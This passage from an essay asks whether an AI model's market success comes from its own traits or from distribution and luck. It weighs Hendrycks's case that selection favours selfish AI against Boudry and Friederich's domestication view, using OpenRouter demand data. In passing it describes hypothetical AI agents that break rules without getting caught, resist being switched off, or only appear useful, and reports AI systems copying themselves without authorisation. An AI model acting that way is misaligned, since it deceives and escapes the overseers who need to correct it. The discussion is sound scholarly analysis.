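# Whether an AI model's success depends on its own traits or on distribution, network effects and luck

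## Why the causes of success matter for whether AI evolves

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that a developer fixes by training the program on data. The best-known kind are language models such as GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, which write text and code on request. Hundreds of millions of people use the most popular models, while a great many others have almost no users. Part of that gap comes from intrinsic traits, which a model has because of its weights, whoever sells it and wherever it appears. For example, some models write better code, make fewer mistakes or have a manner that people like. Success also depends on extrinsic factors, which lie outside the model. A company may have released its model first, put it on phones it already sells, had a famous name or been lucky.

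A dispute in the philosophy of evolution depends partly on how much an AI model's success comes from its own traits rather than from distribution, network effects or luck. Some writers predict that natural selection will shape AI models much as it shaped animals, and that the models will acquire some of animals' nastier habits. Selection can do that only if models spread because of their own traits. The objection is that when a model spreads because of who owns it, selection has little influence on which traits become common, so the prediction has less support.

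### Hendrycks's argument

The best-known form of the prediction comes from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition among companies and among countries will wear down the safety measures that people would otherwise use to decide which AIs survive. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and concludes that the most influential AIs of the future will probably be selfish. "Selfish" here describes any behaviour that spreads an entity's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the entity intends it. A cuckoo that lays its egg in another bird's nest is selfish in this sense.

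Hendrycks describes several ways selfishness could help an AI spread. Suppose one company tells its AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent only not to get caught. The rival's agent has more options, so it will generally do better, and other companies will imitate it. Similarly, people will sooner or later switch off an AI that is easy to switch off, while one that has worked its way into a firm's daily operations will persist. An AI that merely appears useful may also spread as well as one that is useful. In each case a trait of the AI makes it spread faster, and Hendrycks's argument depends on that link.

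To show that selection can act on software at all, Hendrycks turns to three conditions that the evolutionary geneticist Richard Lewontin formulated. Biologists and philosophers have produced several such summaries, and Lewontin's is perhaps the most commonly cited, according to the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, who adds that people often use them to carry evolutionary principles into new domains such as cultural change. Massimo Pigliucci (2009), in a review of Godfrey-Smith's book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, gives Lewontin's wording of 1985, which comes to this:

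1. Variation: the members of a species differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
2. Heredity: the variation is partly heritable, so that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals.
3. Differential fitness: different variants leave different numbers of offspring.

Hendrycks thinks AI easily meets all three conditions. There will be many AIs, because different users want different things. Each generation will resemble the one before it, because developers modify existing models, imitate successful ones, or at least reuse designs and training data. And people will copy or adopt some AIs more than others. The Price equation, a general mathematical description of how a trait changes in a population over time, applies as long as each iteration is similar to the last, so AIs don't have to reproduce the way animals do.

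The condition on fitness requires only that different variants spread at different rates, whatever the reason. If a company installs model A on a billion phones and a smaller firm offers model B on an obscure website, A will spread faster than B. This meets the condition even if the differences between the models play no part in the result. An earlier wording by Lewontin, from 1970, required fitness itself to be heritable, but that doesn't exclude such cases either. A company that puts one model on its phones will probably put the next one there too, so a family of models can keep succeeding even if none of their traits cause the success.

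Informal versions of the argument tend to assume, without comment, that success depends on a model's traits. *The Selfish Machine*, an essay for general readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, states the condition as survival and reproduction "based on these traits", and summarizes Hendrycks's application of it as the claim that the companies with the best and most powerful AIs will win the race. That may be true, but it is an empirical claim about a market and doesn't follow from Lewontin's conditions.

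Hendrycks's own paper includes an example in which both a product's traits and its distribution mattered. Hendrycks describes web browsers as evolving by adding features that attracted users. Microsoft's Internet Explorer had what the paper calls an "environmental advantage": some websites worked only with it, and Microsoft kept users from removing it. But the browser became slow, unstable and insecure, people left it, and Microsoft issued its final version in 2022. Microsoft's newer browser, Edge, shares its underlying technology with Google's Chrome. Hendrycks sees this as the fitter design winning, but Internet Explorer's placement also helped it for a long time while its quality did not. This single case does not show whether placement or quality will matter more for AI.

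### More and less Darwinian populations

In *The Selfish Machine?*, published in *Philosophical Studies*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI may well satisfy Lewontin's conditions but argue that little follows from this. Populations that meet these minimum conditions can still differ greatly in how Darwinian they are, and ruthless animals have come from the strongly Darwinian ones. Boudry and Friederich describe these differences using a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book.

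Godfrey-Smith starts from the idea of a Darwinian population, a set of things that vary, pass on their traits and differ in how much they reproduce. Paradigm cases can build complex adaptations such as eyes by cumulative selection, in which many small improvements add up over generations. Marginal cases meet the minimal conditions but lack some feature that cumulative selection requires, and no sharp line separates the two. Daniel Dennett, in a 2011 set of reviews with Kim Sterelny and David Queller, welcomed this as Darwinism applied to Darwinism itself. He compared the intermediate cases to therapsids, which came between reptiles and mammals and were as real as either.

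The framework places each population in an imaginary space whose axes are the features that matter. Cailin O'Connor (2012), in another review of *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, lists five of them:

- H, fidelity of heredity: how reliably offspring resemble their parents.
- V, abundance of variation: how much the members of the population differ.
- α, competitive interaction: how far one member's reproductive success comes at another's expense.
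- C, continuity of the fitness landscape: how far small changes in traits bring only small changes in reproductive success.
- S, dependence on intrinsic character: how far differences in reproduction depend on what the members themselves are like.

Godfrey-Smith calls the list "obviously incomplete", and he adds further axes later in the book for how things reproduce. Readers remember a cube with H, C and S along its edges. Paradigm cases sit in the corner where all three are high. Dennett explains that lowering each one spoils the process in a different way. When H is very low, copying mistakes destroy adaptations faster than selection can accumulate them. When C is very low, no gradual path leads to better arrangements, so a population gets stuck with poor ones. When S is very low, selection is effectively random because it no longer favours anything for its merits.

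### What low S looks like

S depends on the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic properties. A thing's chemical composition is intrinsic to it. Being somebody's cousin is extrinsic, because it depends on other people. Pigliucci notes that Godfrey-Smith knows how thorny this distinction becomes in philosophy but thinks the basic idea is clear enough to use. O'Connor illustrates it with the length of an animal's limbs, which is intrinsic, and a lightning strike, which is extrinsic.

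Lightning also figures in the standard example, which Richard Burian (2010) uses to explain S in a review of *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. Suppose identical twins are alike in every way that could affect how many children they have. Lightning kills one before he has any, and the other goes on to have a large family. The twins' traits don't explain this difference, because swapping their positions would have swapped their fates. The comparison has to be between the twins as they were before the strike, since the lightning itself causes intrinsic differences between them. S is low only when most of the differences in reproduction across the whole population arise this way. It stays high if lightning strikes occasionally but longer limbs bring a steady advantage.

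Body cells are a less obvious example than the twin and a more instructive one for AI. They divide, pass on their characteristics and vary a little through mutation, so they form a Darwinian population. But only the germ line, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, can leave descendants after the body dies. A liver cell's line will end however many times the cell divides. As Dennett puts Godfrey-Smith's point, the liver cell differs from the germ line in this respect because of its location, not any intrinsic property, so body cells have low S. Boudry and Friederich also include the growth of cells inside an organism among their marginal cases. A liver cell's fate isn't a matter of luck, since anyone who knows where the cell sits can predict it. A population can therefore have low S even when luck plays little part, if position decides which members reproduce. A model that a large company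 builds into its products is more like the liver cell than the twin, because its success owes more to its position than to luck.

The distant ancestors of the cells in multicellular bodies were single-celled organisms that competed with one another and left more or fewer descendants according to their own traits. As multicellular bodies evolved and set aside a germ line, the fate of the remaining cells came to depend on their position in the body. Godfrey-Smith calls this kind of change de-Darwinizing, in which a population moves over evolutionary time from a paradigm case of Darwinian evolution towards a marginal one. O'Connor describes it as an effect of evolution at the level of whole organisms on the population of cells within them. It lowers S, the degree to which differences in reproduction depend on intrinsic traits. Competition among the cells also falls, except in cancer.

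Something similar can be true of culture. A tune may spread because people like it, but Pigliucci points out that its success also depends heavily on a record company's distribution and advertising, and he classes this as a case of low S. Godfrey-Smith takes the broader view that Darwinian models fit culture less well as power among people becomes more unequal. The tune is the closest example in this literature to an AI model, since both are easy to copy, vary in quality, and usually reach the public through companies that differ in reach.

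These ideas also lead Godfrey-Smith to an unusual account of drift, the word biologists use for change in a population that comes from accidents of reproduction rather than differences in traits. He thinks it is a mistake to treat drift and selection as two opposing forces, as biologists often do. On the view that Burian reports, drift is what happens when S and C are both low. When S is low, circumstances largely settle who reproduces. When C is low, the landscape is rugged, so a tiny change in a trait can greatly raise or lower reproductive success, and small steps lead nowhere in particular. Drift gradually gives way to selection as S and C rise. It therefore makes more sense to ask roughly where in this space the spread of AI models lies than to ask whether it is selection or drift. "Drift" would also be an odd word for the effects of a deliberate corporate decision, even where those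 effects lower S just as chance does.

### Whether one number can stand for S

Godfrey-Smith's book raises the problem of how to measure these high and low values, and O'Connor takes it up, starting with heredity (H). Organisms have many traits and may pass on some more faithfully than others, so it is unclear whether H should be the average across all traits or the minimum. Even a single trait is hard to score, because with sexual reproduction it can disappear for a generation and then return.

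Godfrey-Smith responds by giving up precision step by step. Perhaps populations can only score high, intermediate or low, or "perhaps only high and low". The space is a "heuristic device", an aid to thinking, and a feature of a population can be important even if it is hard to express as a number.

O'Connor does not think coarser scores solve the problem, and gives the example of two populations. In one, the whole fitness landscape is moderately smooth. In the other, half the landscape is completely flat, so changes in traits make no difference to fitness, and the other half is rugged. Both landscapes could have the same average smoothness, yet the populations would evolve in quite different ways, and it would be arbitrary to label one "high" and the other "low". Adding enough axes would reveal the difference, but the space would lose the simplicity that made it helpful. O'Connor concludes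 that the space still gives insight as a big picture, provided people are careful about what they use it for.

O'Connor extends the worry to heredity, variation and competition and does not mention S, but it seems to apply to S at least as strongly. Programmers who pay for a model by the amount of text it processes, and who can replace it in an afternoon, may choose almost entirely on its traits, while people who use whatever assistant came with their phone may hardly choose at all. Averaging the two groups would give a middling S that describes neither. For AI, then, a rough judgment of high or low may be the best available, and it should be made separately for each part of the market. Dependence on traits can be measured numerically for some purposes, but those measurements would also have to be made separately for each part.

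### What Boudry and Friederich do with S

Boudry and Friederich brought the Darwinian space into the debate about AI, but they do not say where AI falls on S. They list S among the dimensions, define it as the extent to which success is "not accidental but owing to the individual's characteristics", and then compare AI with organisms on other grounds. They ask whether mutations in AI would come from copying errors or from designers. They also observe that AI companies borrow ideas freely from one another, which mixes the lines of descent, and that engineers can replace a whole design at once, whereas biological evolution mostly has to proceed in small steps.

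Boudry and Friederich call direction by intelligent agents the most important dimension, though it is not on O'Connor's list. It is the degree to which someone with foresight guides the variation and, above all, the selection. Their model for AI is domestication, which they define by human control over reproduction. Breeders made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by deciding which animals had puppies, and people likewise decide which AI systems to develop and release. Domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since an army could breed it for killing, but the outcome depends on what the breeders want. If AIs went feral and copied themselves without human supervision, Boudry and Friederich would share Hendrycks's fears.

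In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. Boudry, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), sees this as close to the contrast between domesticated and blind evolution. They disagree about how safe breeding is and how near the ecosystem scenarios are. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people will be able to judge complex AI only by its outward behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. They also point to AI systems that have already copied themselves without authorisation. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also worked from outward traits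 for millennia without knowing the underlying genetics. Neither the reply nor Boudry's answer discusses S, the degree to which success depends on a model's own traits.

The idea of domestication cannot fill that gap, because who does the selecting is a separate question from whether selection depends on traits. A strict dog breeder controls all reproduction, but S is still high because the dogs succeed or fail by their own temperaments. When lightning determines which animals die, nobody is selecting, and S is low because survival doesn't depend on the animals' traits. We therefore can't yet infer anything about S from the fact that humans control the spread of AI models.

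The value of S matters to both Hendrycks's argument and Boudry and Friederich's. Boudry and Friederich write that consumer preferences are the main selective pressures in a market, and they offer aviation as a hopeful precedent, since flying became safer because passengers cared about safety and airlines competed on it. For AI to follow that path, people would have to notice how models behave and leave the ones they dislike. If most users take whatever comes with their software, a model's selfishness or docility will have little effect on how far it spreads. Low S would thus weaken the forecast that the market will select for selfish AI, but also part of the reassurance that consumers will make AI safer. It would not affect the choices that developers make before release or the rules that governments impose.

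Whether low S makes a population marginal is open to dispute, and nobody can apply that inference to AI without a rough estimate of S. Making that estimate requires evidence about why one AI model gains far more use than another: how much of the difference depends on the models' own traits, how much depends on their makers' position or on chance, and whether the answer differs between groups of users.

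## What counts as success and what counts as a model's own trait

Estimating S requires relating a model's success to its intrinsic traits, and both can be defined in more than one way. Success could mean having the most users or being the model that other developers build on, and these may not be the same model. An animal's limbs clearly belong to the animal, but a model's price or reputation could be counted as a trait of the model or of its seller.

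### Kinds of success

People usually measure a model's success by counting its users or their sessions (single visits or conversations). Companies that sell models to programmers count tokens, the short pieces of text by which they price use, and multiply them by price to get revenue. For open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, people can also count downloads and derivatives, which are models others make by training the weights further on their own data (fine-tuning). A model can also have successors, which are later models that draw on it.

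These measures often conflict. OpenRouter is a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every major developer. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reports that coding agents there used 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 and 118,000 in October. A model's token count can therefore nearly triple without any new users. Token counts are also a poor guide to revenue. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak correlation between a model's price and its use on OpenRouter, with expensive closed models and cheap open ones both attracting heavy traffic. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led OpenRouter in tokens at some point in 2025, according to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). Zhang and colleagues found that Anthropic led in revenue in 106 of 116 weeks.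 These findings are compatible because a cheap model can lead in tokens while earning little. Published estimates of chatbots' market shares can conflict for similar reasons.

A model's revenue can be measured in dollars or as a share of the market, and the two can give different results. Zhang and colleagues followed highly capable models that were still on sale a year after release. The median model lost about nine tenths of its marketplace share, but its revenue in dollars barely changed because total spending in the marketplace grew about twelvefold. Share is closer to what biologists measure, since an animal's descendants become more common only if it leaves more of them than its rivals do.

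The table gives the closest biological counterpart of each measure.

| Measure of success | Closest counterpart |
|---|---|
| Users and sessions | Neither survival nor reproduction; more like food |
| Revenue | Also like food, though it can pay for a successor |
| Tokens served | A rough count of running copies |
| Time in service | Survival |
| Downloads | Copying without change |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | Reproduction with variation |
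| Successors | Reproduction, with the developer doing most of the work |

How long a model survives is a poor measure of how much it is used. Zhang and colleagues report that major developers keep a version available for a median of 16 months, and that versions they have since retired typically stayed in service for eight months after falling below a tenth of their peak share. An open-weight model can survive as a file on a disk with no users. Survival also isn't enough for evolution. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith imagines a population in which disease kills more of one type than another and nobody reproduces. The mix of types changes, but he regards such "culling" as at most a fragment of evolution by natural selection. If companies retired weak models and never built on the strong ones, that would also be culling.

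Reproduction is harder to define. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith starts from the ordinary idea that particular existing individuals are the main cause of a new individual of broadly the same kind. A fine-tuned derivative fits this well. A successor fits less well if its developer trains new weights from scratch and reuses only data and methods, because its parent is then arguably the whole laboratory. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another's outputs, resembles what Godfrey-Smith calls formal reproduction. A retrovirus, for example, supplies the pattern for its offspring, while the infected cell supplies the material. He accepts retroviruses as clear cases of reproduction but has doubts about prions, which are misfolded proteins that make existing proteins misfold too. Distillation into a model that already exists looks more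 like the prion case.

Godfrey-Smith's puzzle about telling reproduction from growth also applies to running copies of a model. When demand rises, a company loads the same weights onto more machines, which could mean that the model has reproduced or that it has grown. An aspen grove can consist of thousands of trunks on one root system, and some botanists treat the whole grove as a single individual because its parts are genetically almost identical. Godfrey-Smith rejects this as a general rule because bacteria also divide without producing anything genetically new, and they plainly evolve. By his reasoning, the running copies can count as separate individuals, and a popular model reproduces more than an unpopular one.

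But exact copies only change the mix of existing models. Cumulative selection needs new variants, which come from derivatives and successors. A closed model with a vast audience may, like the liver cell, leave no lasting lineage if its developer abandons the design. Use matters for evolution to the extent that it affects what developers build next.

### Versions, lines and developers

The answer also depends on what one counts as succeeding. Zhang and colleagues measure the success of each version of a model separately. A version is one fixed set of trained weights with a name, a release date and a price, and it usually stays on sale unchanged after the developer releases a new one. They estimate that a highly capable version's revenue share falls by about 96 percent a year.

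Developers keep their position far better than individual versions do. After a release puts a developer ahead of its main rivals, its lead in capability shrinks by roughly 40 to 50 percent a year, but the extra revenue shows no measurable decline within the year, although that estimate is imprecise. Anthropic kept its long lead in revenue while customers replaced one of its versions with another. In the most striking case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet took more than 80 percent of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025, then lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of Anthropic launching a successor. Rivals released comparable models in the same weeks, so the successor may not explain the whole drop, but part of the lost share went to it.

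A developer is not the real Darwinian individual just because it lasts longer than its model versions. Godfrey-Smith raises a similar problem with a herd of buffalo that grows and then splits, where the herd may have reproduced or only the buffalo may have. AI developers rarely split into new developers that resemble them. They mostly persist and grow, so their success is closer to survival than to reproduction. Versions do have recognisable ancestors and descendants, and a developer's versions together form a lineage.

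Which traits count as intrinsic also depends on the unit. A talented research team is outside the weights of any one version, but it belongs to the developer. Success could therefore depend heavily on developers' traits and only weakly on versions' traits. For predictions about selfish or docile AI, the relevant traits are the version's, because a model's dispositions are in its weights. We can then look at the version's line to see whether those traits are passed on.

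### The swap test

One way to tell intrinsic traits from extrinsic factors is to imagine that two models swap names, prices and placements but keep their own weights. People who open the first company's app would then get the second company's weights under the first company's name. If use stayed with the names and placements, success depended on extrinsic factors, and if it moved with the weights, success depended on intrinsic traits. For most pairs of models, the result would probably fall somewhere in between.

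The imaginary swap has to last for months, because customers need time to notice a difference and act on it. If it lasted only a few days, traits would look unimportant in almost any swap. Zhang and colleagues estimate that even buyers on OpenRouter, who can change models by editing one line of code, take five and a half weeks to make half of their eventual adjustment to a change in the market.

Companies already run parts of this experiment. When a developer makes its newest version the default in its own chatbot, the weights change but the name and placement stay the same. OpenRouter has listed unreleased models under its own name and revealed the developer later, which hides the developer's brand until then. But Zhang and colleagues class those listings as free, so the price was different too.

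A model's price depends partly on the model and partly on the markup its seller chooses. Large models generally need more computation, and some models use many more tokens to finish the same task, so part of the cost comes from the weights. For 43 open-weight models that other companies also run, Zhang and colleagues compared the developer's own price with the cheapest alternative and found that the developer typically charged about 3.7 times as much. If the cheapest seller charges roughly what the model costs to run, most of the developer's price was markup. The markup varied greatly between developers and was large at Alibaba but small at DeepSeek. A fair swap would exchange the markups and leave each model with its own running costs, even though those costs also depend somewhat on the seller's hardware.

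Brand is hard to classify because it carries over from one version of a model to the next. A company may have a good name because its earlier models were good, but the name is extrinsic to the version now on sale, since buyers would welcome a different model just as much if it had the same label. Over a whole line of versions, brand is partly a delayed reward for intrinsic traits, which a study of one year's market will miss.

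User memory, the stored record of a person's earlier conversations and preferences, belongs to the product, as do connections to email, files and other tools. A new version in the same app can use them at once, while a rival's better model starts without them. A model's skill at using memories and tools is intrinsic, but its access to them depends on the product. Prompts are harder to classify because programmers may spend weeks tuning them to the quirks of one version. Switching models after that would disrupt their software and make the original version look irreplaceable. The fair comparison, as with the twins, starts before that work, when the programmers could have tuned their prompts to either model.

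A licence is extrinsic because a developer can change it without changing the model's weights. It still greatly affects reproduction, since it determines whether outsiders may host the model or make derivatives. Unexplained differences in demand between open and closed models are hard to classify as intrinsic or extrinsic. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones with the same benchmark scores, but consistently supplied less than 30 percent of tokens. Buyers may have known of real weaknesses that the benchmarks missed, or trusted familiar companies more. A swap could distinguish between these explanations, but benchmark scores and prices can't.

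Even a perfect swap would show only whether the weights matter, not which trait in them matters. Godfrey-Smith describes a case in which one trait helps its bearers reproduce and the same individuals happen to have a second, useless trait. Both traits become more common, although selection favours only the first. A flattering manner could spread this way if it happened to come with skill at coding.

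### Identical weights under different hosts

Open-weight models come close to providing identical copies whose success can be compared. The company that trains such a model publishes the weights, and many other companies, called hosts, run them and sell access. If two hosts really do run the same weights, the weights can't explain any difference in success between their copies.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied these services in the last three months of 2025, using records from AI Ping, a Chinese service that directs requests to different hosts. AI Ping listed 29 hosts, 23 of which offered the DeepSeek-V3/R1 family. Prices for popular models were mostly close to the developer's own. This is compatible with the figure of 3.7, because Zhang and colleagues compared developers with the single cheapest host. In their data too, DeepSeek charged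 little more than its cheapest competitor.

The services differed much more in other ways. Some hosts began answering sooner or produced text faster, and some accepted shorter documents than others. Some handled over a million requests and responded slowly to fewer than 0.3 percent of them, while others with less traffic responded slowly to nearly 5 percent. Hosts also supported different programming interfaces. Li and colleagues tested 18 hosts and found that an average of 12.2 per model supported OpenAI's format, but only 3.6 supported Anthropic's. Some hosts reported a failed request as a success, so a customer's software could not detect the failure.

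These differences were large enough to matter to customers. On about 1.5 million requests to the model Qwen3-32B, choosing among hosts would have cut the bill by 37.8 percent compared with the official price. For DeepSeek-V3.2, choosing among hosts raised average output speed by about 90 percent. Several of the authors work for the company behind AI Ping, so they have an interest in showing that choosing among hosts is worthwhile. They also did not establish that the answers were equally good.

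The study has two gaps as a comparison of identical models on different hosts. Li and colleagues matched models by name without verifying the weights, and a host may compress or alter a model without renaming it. They also reported demand by model family, not by host. Their evidence therefore shows that the same model can reach customers as quite different services, but not how much those differences affect each copy's success.

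Demirer and colleagues compared hosts of the same model on OpenRouter from day to day and estimated a price elasticity just above one, meaning that when a host cut its price by 10 percent, use of its copy rose by slightly more than 10 percent. They could not completely rule out that prices were responding to demand, and OpenRouter can send requests to cheaper hosts, so not every shift was a customer's decision. Still, this is fairly direct evidence that an extrinsic factor, in this case price, can affect the success of one copy of a model and not another.

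Li and colleagues found very uneven demand across 16 model families. The largest family received 32.0 percent of requests and the top five received 87.4 percent. Older versions such as Qwen2.5-72B kept some of their traffic after newer ones appeared. A fair number of hosts offered QwQ-32B, but few customers called it, so being on sale in many places is a weak advantage, at least where customers choose models by name. The uneven demand is not evidence about S, since either better weights or fame could produce it.

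### Effect size and share of variance

The following measure is a new formalisation and not Godfrey-Smith's own, but it makes one part of S precise:

ln(success) = a + b × trait + everything else

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition and suits a market where some models have thousands of times the use of others. The constant a sets the general level. The number b is the effect of the trait: a model that is one unit better has e^b times the success, other things being equal. If the trait is unrelated to everything else, its share of the variance is:

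share = b² × Var(trait) ÷ Var(ln success)

Var stands for variance, the average squared distance from the mean. A share near 1 means the trait accounts for nearly all the differences in success, and a share near 0 means it accounts for almost none.

Real figures show how much the result depends on which models one compares. Zhang and colleagues estimate that b is 2.74 for capability on OpenRouter, so one more unit of capability multiplies a version's share of tokens by about fifteen. Their unit is the standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) across models with a price. Since May 2025, the standard deviation of capability has been 0.77 of these units among all the versions in use but only 0.28 among the five largest. For illustration, suppose everything else has a variance of 4 in both groups.

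| Models compared | Standard deviation of capability | Variance from capability | Variance from everything else (assumed) | Capability's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All versions in use | 0.77 | 4.45 | 4 | 53% |
| Five largest versions | 0.28 | 0.59 | 4 | 13% |

Capability has the same effect in both rows, so a leading model that improved by one unit would still gain a great deal. But the leading models are so similar in capability that it can't explain much of the difference in their success, just as height explains little about who scores most on a team of very tall basketball players. Capability should therefore account for only a small share of the variation in success among frontier models, even if buyers care intensely about quality.

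Capability's share also depends on the variance assumed for everything else. The five largest versions have all succeeded, so they probably differ less in fame and availability than versions across the whole market do. If everything else had a variance of 1 among them, capability's share would be 37 percent instead of 13. A market that included default assistants on phones might have much more extrinsic variation than OpenRouter, which would lower capability's share even if b stayed the same.

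"Everything else" also includes intrinsic traits that the benchmarks don't measure, such as a pleasant style, so capability's share can understate the role of the weights. It can also overstate that role, because rich, famous companies can afford to train better models, and a simple comparison may then count sales that came from the company's name as an effect of capability. When capability and extrinsic advantages are correlated, part of the variance belongs to both, and no formula can divide that part without an assumption about which causes which.

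The word "heritability" has a similar ambiguity in biology. As Godfrey-Smith explains, some biologists use it for a slope, which measures how much offspring differ for each unit of difference between parents, and others use it for a fraction of the variance. The two agree under standard genetics but can differ in other cases. In the Price equation, the part of a trait's change that comes from differences in reproduction equals the trait's variance multiplied by a slope, which measures how strongly relative reproductive success rises with the trait. Extrinsic factors affect that product only if they correlate with the trait, so a trait that explains a small share of the variance in success isn't necessarily under weak selection.

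The two quantities require different kinds of evidence. An experiment that gave some users a better model and counted how many stayed would estimate b, but not how much of the gap between ChatGPT and an obscure rival comes from quality. If two equally capable models had very different numbers of users, the difference must have come from something other than capability, but b could still be large.

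## How far capability drives demand where buyers can switch

Capability explains a good deal of the demand from OpenRouter's customers, though less than the most striking figures suggest. A model's traits should matter most to buyers who can compare many models and switch easily, and these customers come close to this. Most of them build software that sends text to a model and uses the reply, and one account gives them access to models from nearly every major developer. If capability explained little of their demand, it would be hard to believe that it explained much elsewhere.

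### The data and the capability scale

OpenRouter passes each request to a company that runs the model, and charges a fee of about 5 percent on top of that company's price. It also publishes how many tokens each model processes through its service. Developers rarely release such figures for their own models, so researchers comparing demand across developers often start with OpenRouter's data.

Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the weekly record from 437 archived copies of OpenRouter's rankings page and, for the latest weeks, from its data service. Their panel runs from February 2024 to October 2026 and covers 358 model versions from 41 developers. Weekly traffic grew from 12 billion tokens to 164 trillion over that period. In the median week, the ten largest versions took 88 percent of paid revenue.

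To explain those differences they needed a measure of capability that stays comparable for almost three years. Single benchmarks can't provide it, because models outgrow old tests and testers replace them. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a method from educational testing, which can rank pupils who sat different exams as long as enough of them sat more than one. It treats each result as

score = the test's own constant + (the test's sensitivity × the version's capability) + noise

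and finds the capabilities that best fit all the scores together. The scores came from 40 tests that Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking organisation, ran on the models. GPT-4o, in its version of May 2024, marks zero on the resulting scale, and one unit is the standard deviation among models with a price. The best model on the market improved by about 1.03 units a year, so one unit is roughly a year of progress at the frontier.

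### From choices to a capability coefficient

The next step links capability to demand through a logit model, a standard tool for studying how people choose among products. It gives each version a number V for its general appeal:

V = θ × capability − λ × ln(price) + other features + developer constant + week constant

The other features are the version's speed, the length of text it accepts, whether it reasons at length before answering and whether it is open-weight. Each buyer then adds a private amount to every V, to reflect needs and tastes that the researcher can't observe, and picks the version with the highest total. If the private amounts follow a distribution that economists commonly assume for this purpose, the proportion of buyers who pick version i is

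share of i = e^(V of i) ÷ the sum of e^V over all the options

One option has to serve as the baseline, with V set to zero. Here it consists of free versions and small models without benchmark scores. Dividing the share of version i by the share of the baseline gets rid of the awkward sum, and taking logarithms leaves

ln(share of i) − ln(share of the baseline) = V of i

The left side of the equation comes from OpenRouter's token counts. V, on the right, is a plain sum, so a regression can find the best-fitting values of θ and λ.

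Zhang and colleagues estimated the capability coefficient θ, which appeared earlier as b, at 2.74 from 11,004 weekly observations of 261 versions. Suppose one developer sells two versions in the same week with the same price and features, and one is a unit more capable. Their V's differ by 2.74, so the more capable version's share is e^2.74, or about 15.5, times the other's. With a standard error of 0.37, the plausible range is roughly 7 to 32 times. A lead of 0.1 units, about five weeks of frontier progress, multiplies use by e^0.274, an increase of about 30 percent.

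The factor of fifteen applies to the ratio between a version's share and the rest of the market, rather than to the share itself. One more unit of capability would take a version from 1 percent of the market to about 13 percent, or from 10 percent to about 63 percent, if all its rivals stayed the same.

Price seems to matter less than capability, but the estimate of its effect is uncertain. With λ at 0.69, a version one unit behind would have to sell for about a fiftieth of its rival's price to attract the same use. Zhang and colleagues think 0.69 is probably too low, because expensive versions tend to have merits that aren't recorded in the data. At the top of their range, where λ is about 2, a quarter of the rival's price would be enough. The capability estimate is more robust. It falls to 2.0 if the scale uses only tests of agents' work, but that still means a sevenfold advantage. An index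 that the research group Epoch AI built from other benchmarks gives similar results.

### Why old versions lose their buyers

A model version loses buyers even though its weights never change and its price rarely does. The typical frontier version (one in the top tenth for capability at release) had lost half its revenue share twelve weeks after its first month on sale, and three quarters after twenty weeks.

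Zhang and colleagues used the logit model to estimate where the buyers went. A version's share can fall because its own appeal drops or because the alternatives improve. To separate these causes, the researchers assumed that versions more than 26 weeks old with unchanged prices keep a constant appeal. If the combined share of these old versions shrinks, the alternatives must have improved, and the researchers could use token counts to see which ones gained. They estimated that newer versions from rival developers took about 84 percent of the share that a frontier version lost in its first year, and its own developer's newer versions took about 14 percent.

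The split is uncertain because it comes from only 28 versions. The statistical range for the rivals' part runs from 63 to 112 percent, and it can exceed 100 because a version may gain appeal of its own while rivals take its buyers. If the reference versions have to be a year old, the rivals' part drops to about half. If buyers tend to stay with a developer they already use, the developer's own successors account for about a third.

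This evidence supports a high S only if newer versions win because they are better, but they might win partly because they are new. Developers promote their latest version, coding tools add it to their menus, and curious customers try it. A developer's more capable versions are usually also its more recent ones, and the main equation has no separate term for age, so some of the fifteenfold effect may come from newness.

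The speed of the decline is evidence for capability. If buyers leave because rivals have become more capable, the logit model predicts that

yearly fall in ln(share) = θ × (1 − the version's own share) × yearly growth in capability

A frontier version has an average share of 1.6 percent in its first year, so the predicted fall in its log share over a year is 2.74 × 0.984 × 1.03, or 2.78, which leaves about 6 percent of its original share. The bookkeeping, which uses neither θ nor the growth in capability, gives a fall of 2.56, which leaves about 8 percent. The formula also works well on average across twelve kinds of use, including for versions released after the period used to estimate the coefficients. Versions fade faster in the uses where capability matters more, which novelty alone would not explain unless buyers in those uses also follow new releases more closely.

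When Zhang and colleagues analyzed individual releases, however, they found no relationship between how capable a new rival was and how much share existing versions lost over eight weeks. They point out that each eight-week window contains about three comparable releases, which makes their effects hard to separate. That explanation is reasonable, but these data still don't answer the most direct question, whether a better newcomer takes more share from its rivals than a mediocre one does.

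### Programming, trivia and the uses in between

OpenRouter sorts requests into twelve kinds of use, and Zhang and colleagues estimated a capability coefficient for each. The table shows some of these uses. The half-life is how long a frontier version takes to lose half its share of the tokens in a given use.

| Use | Share of sorted tokens | Capability coefficient | Effect of one more unit | Half-life |
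|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 50.7% | 3.03 | × 21 | 9 weeks |
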